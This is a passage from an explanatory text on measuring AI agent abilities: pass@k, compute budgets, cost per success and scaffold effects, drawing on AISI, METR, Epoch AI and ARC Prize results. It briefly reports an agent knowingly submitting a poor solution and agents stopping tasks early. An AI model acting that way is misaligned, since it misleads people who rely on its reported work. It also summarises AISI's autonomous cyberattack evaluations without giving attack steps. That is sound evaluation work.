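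For example, suppose the original model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems. Training raises its chance on one to 60% but lowers its chance on the other to zero. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 30%, while its average pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants an answer on the first attempt, but only the original model can solve the second problem.

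The researchers also checked whether the original models had just guessed. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to school-level problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. The original model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution contained valid reasoning. The same was true of 5 out of 6 AIME problems, after they left out one unclear case. These are small samples, but the results on coding, where guessing is much harder, showed the same pattern.

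Yue and colleagues interpret pass@k at large k as the boundary of what a model can solve. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) similarly treats it as a measure of a model's potential, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct solution only if the model produces one during training. This is a good reason to measure pass@k before training a model, but the boundary depends on k. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that picking tokens at random would eventually solve any problem, but argue that their values of k are within practical limits.

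Later work suggests that Yue and colleagues' result depends on the kind of task and training. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied both the number of attempts, k, and the number of rounds of tool use allowed. For agents that use tools, the trained model's lead grew as k increased, the opposite of what they had found. The improvement came mainly from how the agent used the information it retrieved, and less from what it searched for.

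When every attempt at a problem fails, ordinary reinforcement learning has no success to strengthen. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) changed the training to address this. The researchers used large numbers of attempts to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, and gave the model a teacher's help on a few of them. Once the model solved these problems some of the time, reinforcement learning could make the new solutions more common. This method raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training did.

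Together, these results make it likely that reinforcement learning can sometimes add abilities. A claim that training improved a model should include results for several values of k, because a higher pass@1 alone can't show whether the trained model solves problems that the original couldn't.

### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has made one of the clearest claims of possibility. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16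 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

AISI concluded that the model can at least attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it has access to them. Three complete attacks are enough to support this claim, and the seven failures don't count against it. AISI didn't claim that the model could attack well-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

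Those conditions also affect what 3 successes in 10 attempts means outside the simulation. The invented agent had the same result on the 16-hour task, so the estimate of pass@5 is again 92%. But an attacker gets five fresh attempts only if nobody responds to the first. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders and they close the way in, the relevant figure is pass@1, which was 30% in the simulation and may be lower on a defended network.

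AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of the same model later completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version's success adds little to the claim that such an attack is possible, since the earlier version had already completed one. But it raises the estimate of pass^3 from 0.8% to 17%, which matters to anyone concerned about how reliably the model would work for an attacker.

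The newer version did change what was known to be possible on AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower. It completed the attack, which involves industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it. AISI had warned against concluding from those failures that the earlier version was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers.

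## Setting the budget of compute, time and money

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that no model finished that attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 20 million, Claude Mythos Preview would almost certainly have failed all ten attempts.

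A compute budget is the limit on the tokens, running time or money that an agent may use in one attempt. The success rate usually changes with the budget, so a published score is one point on a curve of success rate against budget.

### What happens at the limit

When an attempt reaches its limit, the scaffold stops the agent and the grader marks whatever work exists, usually as a fail. In the final score, this failure looks the same as a wrong answer.

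Suppose the invented agent's ten attempts at the 16-hour task each had a limit of $50. The three successes cost $20, $35 and $45. Two attempts produced wrong solutions and cost $25 each, and the other five used the full $50 without finishing. The total is $400, or $40 per attempt. We can work out the results under a lower limit by cutting the same attempts short at that amount.

| Limit per attempt | Successes in ten attempts | Total spent |
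|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 | $200 |
| $40 | 2 | $345 |
| $50 | 3 | $400 |

We can't tell from the record what would happen at $100. Five attempts were unfinished, so the number of successes could be anything from 3 to 8.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, recommends drawing budget curves by applying lower limits to attempts that have already finished. This removes the random variation that comes from comparing different attempts. But an agent that can see its remaining budget may work differently under a tighter limit.

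*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) reports how often a token limit cuts off an answer. Yang and Hou gave Qwen and DeepSeek models the same mathematics problems, with at most 2,048 tokens per answer. The Qwen models ran out of tokens before giving a final answer in 49 of 450 cases (11%), and the DeepSeek models in 5 of 300 (2%). On multiple-choice science questions, this never happened in 750 answers. The same limit can therefore disadvantage one model more than another.

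With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek models finished all five answers that the lower limit had cut off, three correctly and two incorrectly. The models in this experiment wrote a single response without tools, so the percentages don't carry over to agents. Yang and Hou's advice to report the number of attempts that ended without an answer separately from the number that gave a wrong one also applies to agents.

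An agent that often reaches its token limit won't necessarily do better with a higher one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, but a much larger limit barely raised its success rate. The model may have been stuck long before it ran out of tokens.

### One long attempt or several short ones

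A firm with $100 to spend on the 16-hour task could make one attempt with a limit of $100 or two with a limit of $50 each. One longer attempt gives the agent more time to correct and extend its work, while a second attempt lets it start again, possibly with a better plan. A claim should therefore state the budget per attempt and the number of attempts separately. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) does this for another set of open mathematics problems, where models get four attempts with one million output tokens each.

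*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared the two ways of spending a budget across four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated the quality of solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because if one group has ten times as many attempts as another, the odds are 10 to 1 that the larger group contains the best attempt.

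Solutions kept improving throughout the range as a single session got longer. At first, a longer session could gain more than 400 points per tenfold increase in length, but the gain later fell below that. From then on, starting fresh sessions was a better use of tokens, if someone could pick out the best result. The budget at which this happened varied by agent and task.

Fresh attempts help less when the agent keeps making the same mistake. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity benchmark, reports that agents mostly failed again when given a second attempt without guidance. Feedback on the first attempt raised success rates by 5 to 7 percentage points. A restart may also just continue the old attempt. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a research system that restarts each agent by resuming its old conversation, including its decision to stop, so the extra computation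 mostly repeats that decision.

### Whether success keeps rising

On hard cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of short cyber exercises required at least 10 million tokens to solve. On two software benchmarks, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%.

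Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI took the successful run by any agent that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time the task takes a human. The token count grew as human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task four times as long needs about 2.6 to 4 times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary widely around this trend.

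A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and a claim about the hardest task a model can solve depends on those tasks. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. It also made progress look faster. The trend over the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

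More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and also found that the benefit of a larger token budget varied by benchmark. In CyberGym-E2E, doubling the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes raised success substantially, but a further 30 minutes added less.

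Models also stop benefiting from a larger budget at different points. In *Beyond Success Rate*, most models gained little on Cybench after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800. A tester who set the limit based on the other models would have underestimated DeepSeek.

If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. A level curve supports the stronger claim that this agent gained little from extra budget over the range tested. It doesn't show that the model has reached its limit, because a better scaffold might use tokens that the current one wastes. It is also weak evidence about much larger budgets. On The Last Ones, for example, a curve of completed attacks would have been flat at zero up to 30 million tokens, and the average number of steps completed would have been more informative. AISI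 warns that its plateaus could shift with larger samples.

### What a success costs

If failures are easy to recognise, a user can rerun the agent until it succeeds. On average, this costs

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

On the 16-hour task, the invented agent costs $40 an attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, so each success costs $133. A person earning $100 an hour would cost $1,600. If checking each attempt costs another $100, an attempt costs $140 and a success costs $467. The agent would still be cheaper than the person as long as its success rate stayed above about 9%. Discarding the five unfinished attempts unread would halve the number of checks and lower the cost per success to $300.

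Few users will retry forever. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, add a cap of K attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability S, the chance of completing the task is pass@K, or 1 − (1 − S)^K, and

expected number of attempts = (1 − (1 − S)^K) / S

The cost per success is the expected number of attempts times the cost of each attempt, divided by the chance of completing the task. The terms containing K cancel, leaving the original formula. The invented agent completes the task 66% of the time with a cap of three attempts and 97% of the time with a cap of ten. Each success costs $133 in both cases, but the agent fails more often with the lower cap, and the firm then has to pay a person $1,600.

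The same formula shows why a model that uses less energy per step can use more per completed task. Siraj and Barbati compare a model that gets 95% of steps right with one that gets 99% right but uses ten times as much energy per step. If one wrong step makes the whole task fail, the first model uses less energy per completed task for tasks of up to about 55 steps, and more for longer ones. In their experiments with real models, a small model used almost four times as much energy per completed 100-step task as a larger one.

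The average cost of a success, $133, is too small a budget to count on getting one. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines the reliable work budget as the smallest budget that reaches a required probability of success. The invented agent has a 12% chance (0.7^6) of failing six times in a row and an 8% chance of failing seven times in a row. A 90% chance of at least one success therefore takes seven attempts, which cost $280, or $980 with checks. In the paper's own example, 90% reliability takes 22 attempts for a model that succeeds 10% of the time and 5 for one that succeeds 40% of the time.

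Sunehag's budget includes the work of testing results and choosing among them. A correct solution that the system throws away doesn't count. If the success rate levels off below the required probability, the reliable work budget is infinite.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, publishes the cost per task beside each score. Dividing the cost by the score gives the cost per solved task. An agent that scores 60% at $3 per task costs $5 per solved task, while one that scores 40% at $1 per task costs $2.50.

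### Two open problems or five

Epoch AI's test of open mathematics problems shows how much a headline can depend on the budget. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. For the test, Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he judged especially interesting and difficult. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

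Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. The two solutions cost $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Every failed attempt by the five models ended because the budget ran out. With a $200 limit, the same attempts by Astra would also have scored 0%.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Counting all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

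| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Each solution to the last three problems cost at least $300, so repeating the original test might never have found them. The larger budget per attempt probably mattered more than the number of attempts, though changes to the setup may also have helped. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems solved none of them.

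The score of 2 is a corrected figure. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so their software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much. When they recalculated every cost from the token counts, the failed attempts came to $545 to $572 each, and Astra's disproof of problem 1 came to $405. They removed that solution from the score because it exceeded the $300 limit. The same run therefore gives 3 of 68 at a limit of about $550 and 2 of 68 at $300.

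The recalculation can't show how Astra would have worked under the intended limit, because its budget display still showed about $140 remaining when it had really spent $300. The run also cost more than the $20,000 that Adamczewski and Bloom give, a figure that matches the intended limit. At the real prices, the 65 unsuccessful attempts alone cost over $35,000.

Epoch AI puts the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000 ($300 divided by 3%), averaged over trying every problem on the list once. Spending another $10,000 the same way would probably solve problems 74 and 126 again, so this figure isn't the cost of solving a new problem. Problem 74 cost about $160 per solution, while most problems on the list remained unsolved at every amount Epoch AI tried.

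The 2 of 68 result is the right one for comparing models, because all five faced the same problems with nominally the same budget. The 5 of 68 result is the right one for a claim about what is possible, if the claim includes the $220,000. Neither result gives the share of these problems that Astra is capable of solving. Formalising a proof in Lean also uses part of the budget, so a model may find a proof and then run out of money while formalising it. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page AI-generated proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

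Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from any source by 29 October 2026, and attributes many of them to an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Those proofs show that some AI system could solve many of the problems Astra failed. They don't show what Astra could have done with more money, because they came from a model that OpenAI hasn't released.

### When a person becomes the better buy

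METR (2026) acknowledges that its time horizon method doesn't fully specify a budget. The gap matters little if an agent stops improving long before it has cost as much as a person, but a lot if it is still improving at that point. In July METR proposed a second measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a human and an agent, each given that much money, achieve the same improvement. The agent does better with a smaller budget, and the human does better with a larger one.

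METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates to conclude that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

Six models then worked on the code from a March 2026 record, each with a budget of about $10,000 for model use and experiments. After METR reran the results to remove lucky timings, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement, while GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Their horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost.

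| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When the assumed human cost rises tenfold, Opus 4.8's horizon rises 120-fold. METR admits this sensitivity and trusts comparisons between models more, though even the order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reverses in the first row. The horizons also include improvements that the contest's maintainer would reject. He would accept changes that account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

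The measure suits work with a score that can keep improving, such as making a program faster. It also needs the agent's gains to shrink sooner than a person's, because otherwise the two curves never cross and the horizon doesn't exist. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR hadn't tested the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the best current horizon may be above $3,300.

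### Money, tokens or hours

Token prices fall quickly, so a claim in dollars can soon be out of date. If prices halved, Astra's $405 disproof of problem 1 would cost about $203, and its score at a $300 limit would rise from 3% to 4% without any change to the model. Tokens are a steadier unit for following one model or repeating a test, which is why *Stateless Language Agents* uses them.

But tokens from different models aren't equivalent. In CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly on small dollar budgets because its tokens were expensive, but it could achieve the best results with a large enough budget. Token counts also leave out other costs. In most of METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost, and lower token prices don't reduce the cost of a person's time. If token prices halved, the invented agent's cost per success would fall from $133 to $67 without checks, but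 only from $467 to $400 with them.

Running time is the worst unit for comparing models because it depends on the speed of the servers and the grader, and because several agents working in parallel can use far more compute in an hour than one agent can. Running time matters mainly to a user with a deadline.

An evaluator should record the tokens used in each attempt, the price per token, the date and any other costs. Anyone can then recalculate the cost at new prices, as Adamczewski and Bloom did.

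Falling prices also make large budgets more realistic. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. The invented agent's $50 limit is also about 3% of the $1,600 a person would cost. A firm that would otherwise pay $1,600 could afford far more than $50 per attempt, so it should test the agent at a higher limit before deciding that the 16-hour task is too hard for it.

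## Fixing the scaffold

A different scaffold, like a larger budget, could get the invented agent through the 16-hour task. Suppose the firm keeps the same model and the $50 limit but switches to a second scaffold, and the agent now succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts at that task instead of 3. If the required success rate is 50%, the hardest task the agent can solve is now the 16-hour task instead of the 4-hour one. If the other results stay the same, the average success rate over all fifty attempts rises only from 56% to 60%.

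### The parts of a scaffold

A scaffold repeats a short cycle, which *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides into three procedures. One assembles the text the model receives, one carries out the action the model chooses and records the result, and one decides when to stop.

The text includes instructions on what to do and often on how to do it. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, have much more elaborate instructions than METR's research scaffolds and tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. A list can help organize a long task, but it can also keep the model following a bad plan. METR (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 noticed only at the last of its four planned steps that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

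Tools can determine whether a task is possible. An agent that can run code can test a repair and correct it, but without that tool it has to get the repair right without testing it. Internet access lets an agent read a manual that the task requires, though it may also let the agent find the answer online.

Memory management matters most on long tasks. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When an attempt exceeds that limit, the scaffold has to delete earlier text or replace it with a summary. If it deletes the wrong part, the agent may repeat work it has done. Short tasks never reach the limit, so poor memory management can make the agent fail the hardest tasks without affecting the easy ones.

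ReAct, a common research scaffold, runs a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. METR's Triframe adds sub-agents, which are further calls to the model with their own roles. Before every action, one sub-agent advises on strategy, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the best-rated one. This may catch a mistake before it happens, but each action uses more tokens.

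The stopping rule determines when an attempt is over. METR saw GPT-5 end many runs in Codex with a short report and an offer of further help, though there was no user to reply. An agent that stops like this halfway through a long task fails it, and METR thinks telling the agent not to give up early could moderately improve results.

Safeguards can also end an attempt. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a study of question answering, reports that a provider's content filter cut off 28 runs, all on the same two questions. Such failures show what a customer would experience, but not what the model could do with the filter off. The difference matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where filters are likely to block many of the tasks.

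### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

The clearest example of why the scaffold matters is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a typical person. An agent that needs twice as many actions on a level gets (1/2)², or 25%, for that level. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean the agent solved 62.7% of the games.

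When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on hidden games with two scaffolds, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness, which is the same for all providers, carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both scaffolds at every level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

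| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results on each scaffold and come from different effort settings, but the gap is large in every row. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than its best score on the Standard harness.

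ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare providers because every model gets the same minimal interface. The interface supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the model has to decide what is worth writing down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to do this. Its original paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also argues for a plain set-up so that the benchmark measures how well a model copes with problems nobody prepared it for, rather than how much human ingenuity went into the scaffold.

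OpenAI had already argued for the other approach in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

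OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products retain that reasoning. A test that removes it therefore measures the model under conditions few users will meet. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra later showed the same effect. The two settings also contain no hints about the games, so hints can't explain the improvement. ARC Prize now reports both results.

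The Standard result is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the Provider Adapter result is better evidence of what Astra can do. Comparing one model's Standard score with another's Provider Adapter score is meaningless. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. On OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt similarly says that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, without mentioning that this was on the Provider Adapter.

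### Large gaps and small ones

Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, using the two easier of the benchmark's three levels. Besides ReAct, he tested a planner-actor-rater scaffold, in which one role plans, another acts and a third checks the answer, and a planner-then-executor scaffold, which writes a complete plan before using any tools. He ran five models on each, with three attempts per question. A software fault crashed many attempts by the Anthropic models on the two planning scaffolds, and the results depend on how one counts those crashes. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 4.7:

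| Scaffold | Level 1, crashes as failures | Level 1, crashes left out | Level 2, crashes as failures | Level 2, crashes left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 83% | 83% | 56% | 56% |
| Planner-actor-rater | 76% | 81% | 70% | 84% |
| Planner-then-executor | 70% | 84% | 66% | 82% |
| Gap between best and worst | 13 points | 3 points | 14 points | 28 points |

Leaving out the crashed attempts nearly closes the gap on the easier questions and doubles it on the harder ones. A firm that would use exactly this software should count a crash as a failure. For a claim about the model, it would be best to repeat the crashed attempts, but Starace had no clean repeats. Leaving out these attempts may make the planning scaffolds look better than they are, because the fault tended to occur after the software had shortened a long conversation, and long conversations are probably more common on hard questions.

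Part of the 28 points may also come from the tools, since the ReAct agent had a web browser while the others had a search tool and a text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's Level 2 success rates with them differed by only about 1 point. Those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, were 51% with planner-actor-rater and 24% with planner-then-executor. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. That was true of the Anthropic models on Level 1 when crashes were excluded, but on Level 2 Opus had the largest gap of all.

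METR found much smaller effects on its own tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex to test the common suspicion that its simple scaffolds underrate models that companies have tuned for their own products. To see whether the differences could be chance, it resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat its Triframe scaffold in 14.5%. Claude Code's results were still rising at its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated that test with 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. Claude Code and Codex might do better in ordinary use, where a person often checks on the work.

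In January 2026 METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, a framework from AISI. It measured five models on the same tasks with both. The horizons changed by between 5% and 35%, some up and some down. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates on Vivaria, which METR takes as evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. But on METR's enlarged task suite, o3's horizons were almost the same, at 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect.

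A strong model may need very little scaffolding on familiar coding work, but a small gap between scaffolds on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a small gap on another, even for the same model and similar work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. Results for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on the harder SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

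Some of these gaps are also partly due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold on 15 customer-service tasks moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 27 points. Repeating one test of a Claude model with nothing changed moved the result by 13 points.

### Why a weak scaffold gives only a lower bound

Improving the scaffold is a large part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. A better scaffold might turn some failures into successes, so a result obtained with a poor scaffold is a lower bound on the model's ability.

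*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives an early estimate of how far above the bound a model might be. It reviews methods for improving a finished model, including tools, better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and further training on better data. To compare gains across benchmarks, it estimates how many times more training computation would have produced the same improvement. For example, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, though GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much computation. The gain from the tools was therefore equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training computation.

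Most of the methods improved performance more than a 5-fold increase in training computation would have, and adapting the model typically cost less than 1% as much as training it. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's papers and didn't have much confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often specific to one kind of task, whereas more training tends to help with many.

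Researchers have since measured gains directly. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. His own 28-point gap and OpenAI's tripled score are similar in size. These results aren't measured in training computation, so they neither confirm nor refute the 5-fold estimate, but they show that large gains remain possible with much stronger models.

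Ruling out a dangerous ability is difficult because developers and users can improve the scaffold after the test, and many more people can afford to do that than can afford to train a leading model. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level of ability considered dangerous. Outside testers also can't easily tell how much better a model could do. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on OpenAI's own statements about elicitation.

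A better scaffold raises the lower bound only if the solution still comes from the model. To make this point, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying the moves of human players.

### Scaffolds that fit only the test

Few scaffolds contain a benchmark's answers, but a developer who keeps adjusting one until the score rises may be fitting it to those particular tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method in which an agent studies its failures, rewrites the scaffold and tries again. The researchers used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The agent revised the scaffold using 45 of the tasks, 10 others were used to pick the best version, and the researchers tested that version on the remaining 34.

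Averaged over three models, the success rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2% with both the original scaffold and the new one. When the researchers instead tuned and tested on the same tasks, the method seemed to work, and agents solved 79% of tasks at least once in five attempts. But agents using the original scaffold solved 82% in five attempts, so most of the apparent improvement had come from trying more often.

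People who build scaffolds by hand can run into the same problem. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on games the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, a scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with and without it. The model could play the first game when given the right strategy, but that strategy didn't carry over to every new game.

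Testing on held-back tasks from the same benchmark may not reveal that a scaffold is tuned to that benchmark. A scaffold full of general advice about ARC-AGI-3 may do well on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games and be useless for anything else. The held-back tasks therefore have to cover the range of work in the claim. If the claim is about software, they should include projects unlike those the developer used for tuning.

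An agent may instead adapt its own scaffold during the attempt. Wang and colleagues let agents write new tools, notes and instructions for themselves while playing ARC-AGI-3, within a limit of 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8's average score on the public games rose from 43.3% to 77.5%. The model made the changes itself, so it is fair to credit it with the improvement, as long as the claim says that the agent could rewrite its scaffold and learn from the game as it played.

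### Which scaffold to use

Evaluators can defend using one scaffold for every model, the best scaffold for each model, or the scaffold that users will get.

When comparing models or following a trend, it is natural to use the same scaffold for every model, so that a difference in scores can't come from giving one model better software. But a shared scaffold, like a shared prompt, can favour one model. In METR's preliminary tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Running every model with several scaffolds reduces this bias.

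Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how much several scaffolds would help. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in scores that reflects the differences one wants to rank. Across nine benchmarks, it was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking particular combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. However many tasks the evaluator adds, the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed

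V / (V + W/n)

V is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, W is the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. On the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, adding infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

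They also found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average score. The hardest task the agent solves may therefore differ between two scaffolds with the same leaderboard score.

Testers should use the best scaffold for each model when they want to show that something is possible or try to rule it out. To rule out a dangerous ability, they should also switch off safeguards where they can. If they compare models, they have to put similar effort into each model's scaffold. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the rest. Testers should state in the claim how much work went into the scaffold, because failure after an afternoon of tuning is much weaker evidence that a model can't do the task than failure after a month.

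A firm deciding whether to rely on an agent should test it in the scaffold the firm will use, with the same tools, permissions and safeguards. A higher score achieved with a laboratory's private scaffold doesn't help a customer who can't buy that scaffold.

The firm can use the invented agent's 5 successes in 10 if it will run the agent with the second scaffold, although the difference between 3 and 5 successes could easily be chance. If the developer tuned that scaffold on this task, the firm should first try it on other 16-hour tasks.

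It is harder to say whether the improvement is a fact about the model. Harding and Sharadin's definition counts the scaffold as one of the background conditions, which the evaluator may vary. If the second scaffold doesn't supply the solution, the model's ability to do this task half the time with that scaffold is a fact about the model. But the 16-hour figure isn't a property of the model alone, because a third scaffold might change it again.

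The agent's score on the second scaffold also can't be fairly compared with another model's score on the first. Suppose a rival solved the 16-hour task in 4 of 10 attempts on the first scaffold, where the invented agent solved it in 3. The agent's 5 on the second scaffold doesn't show that it is better than the rival, because the rival might solve the task 7 times there.

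## Checking for contamination

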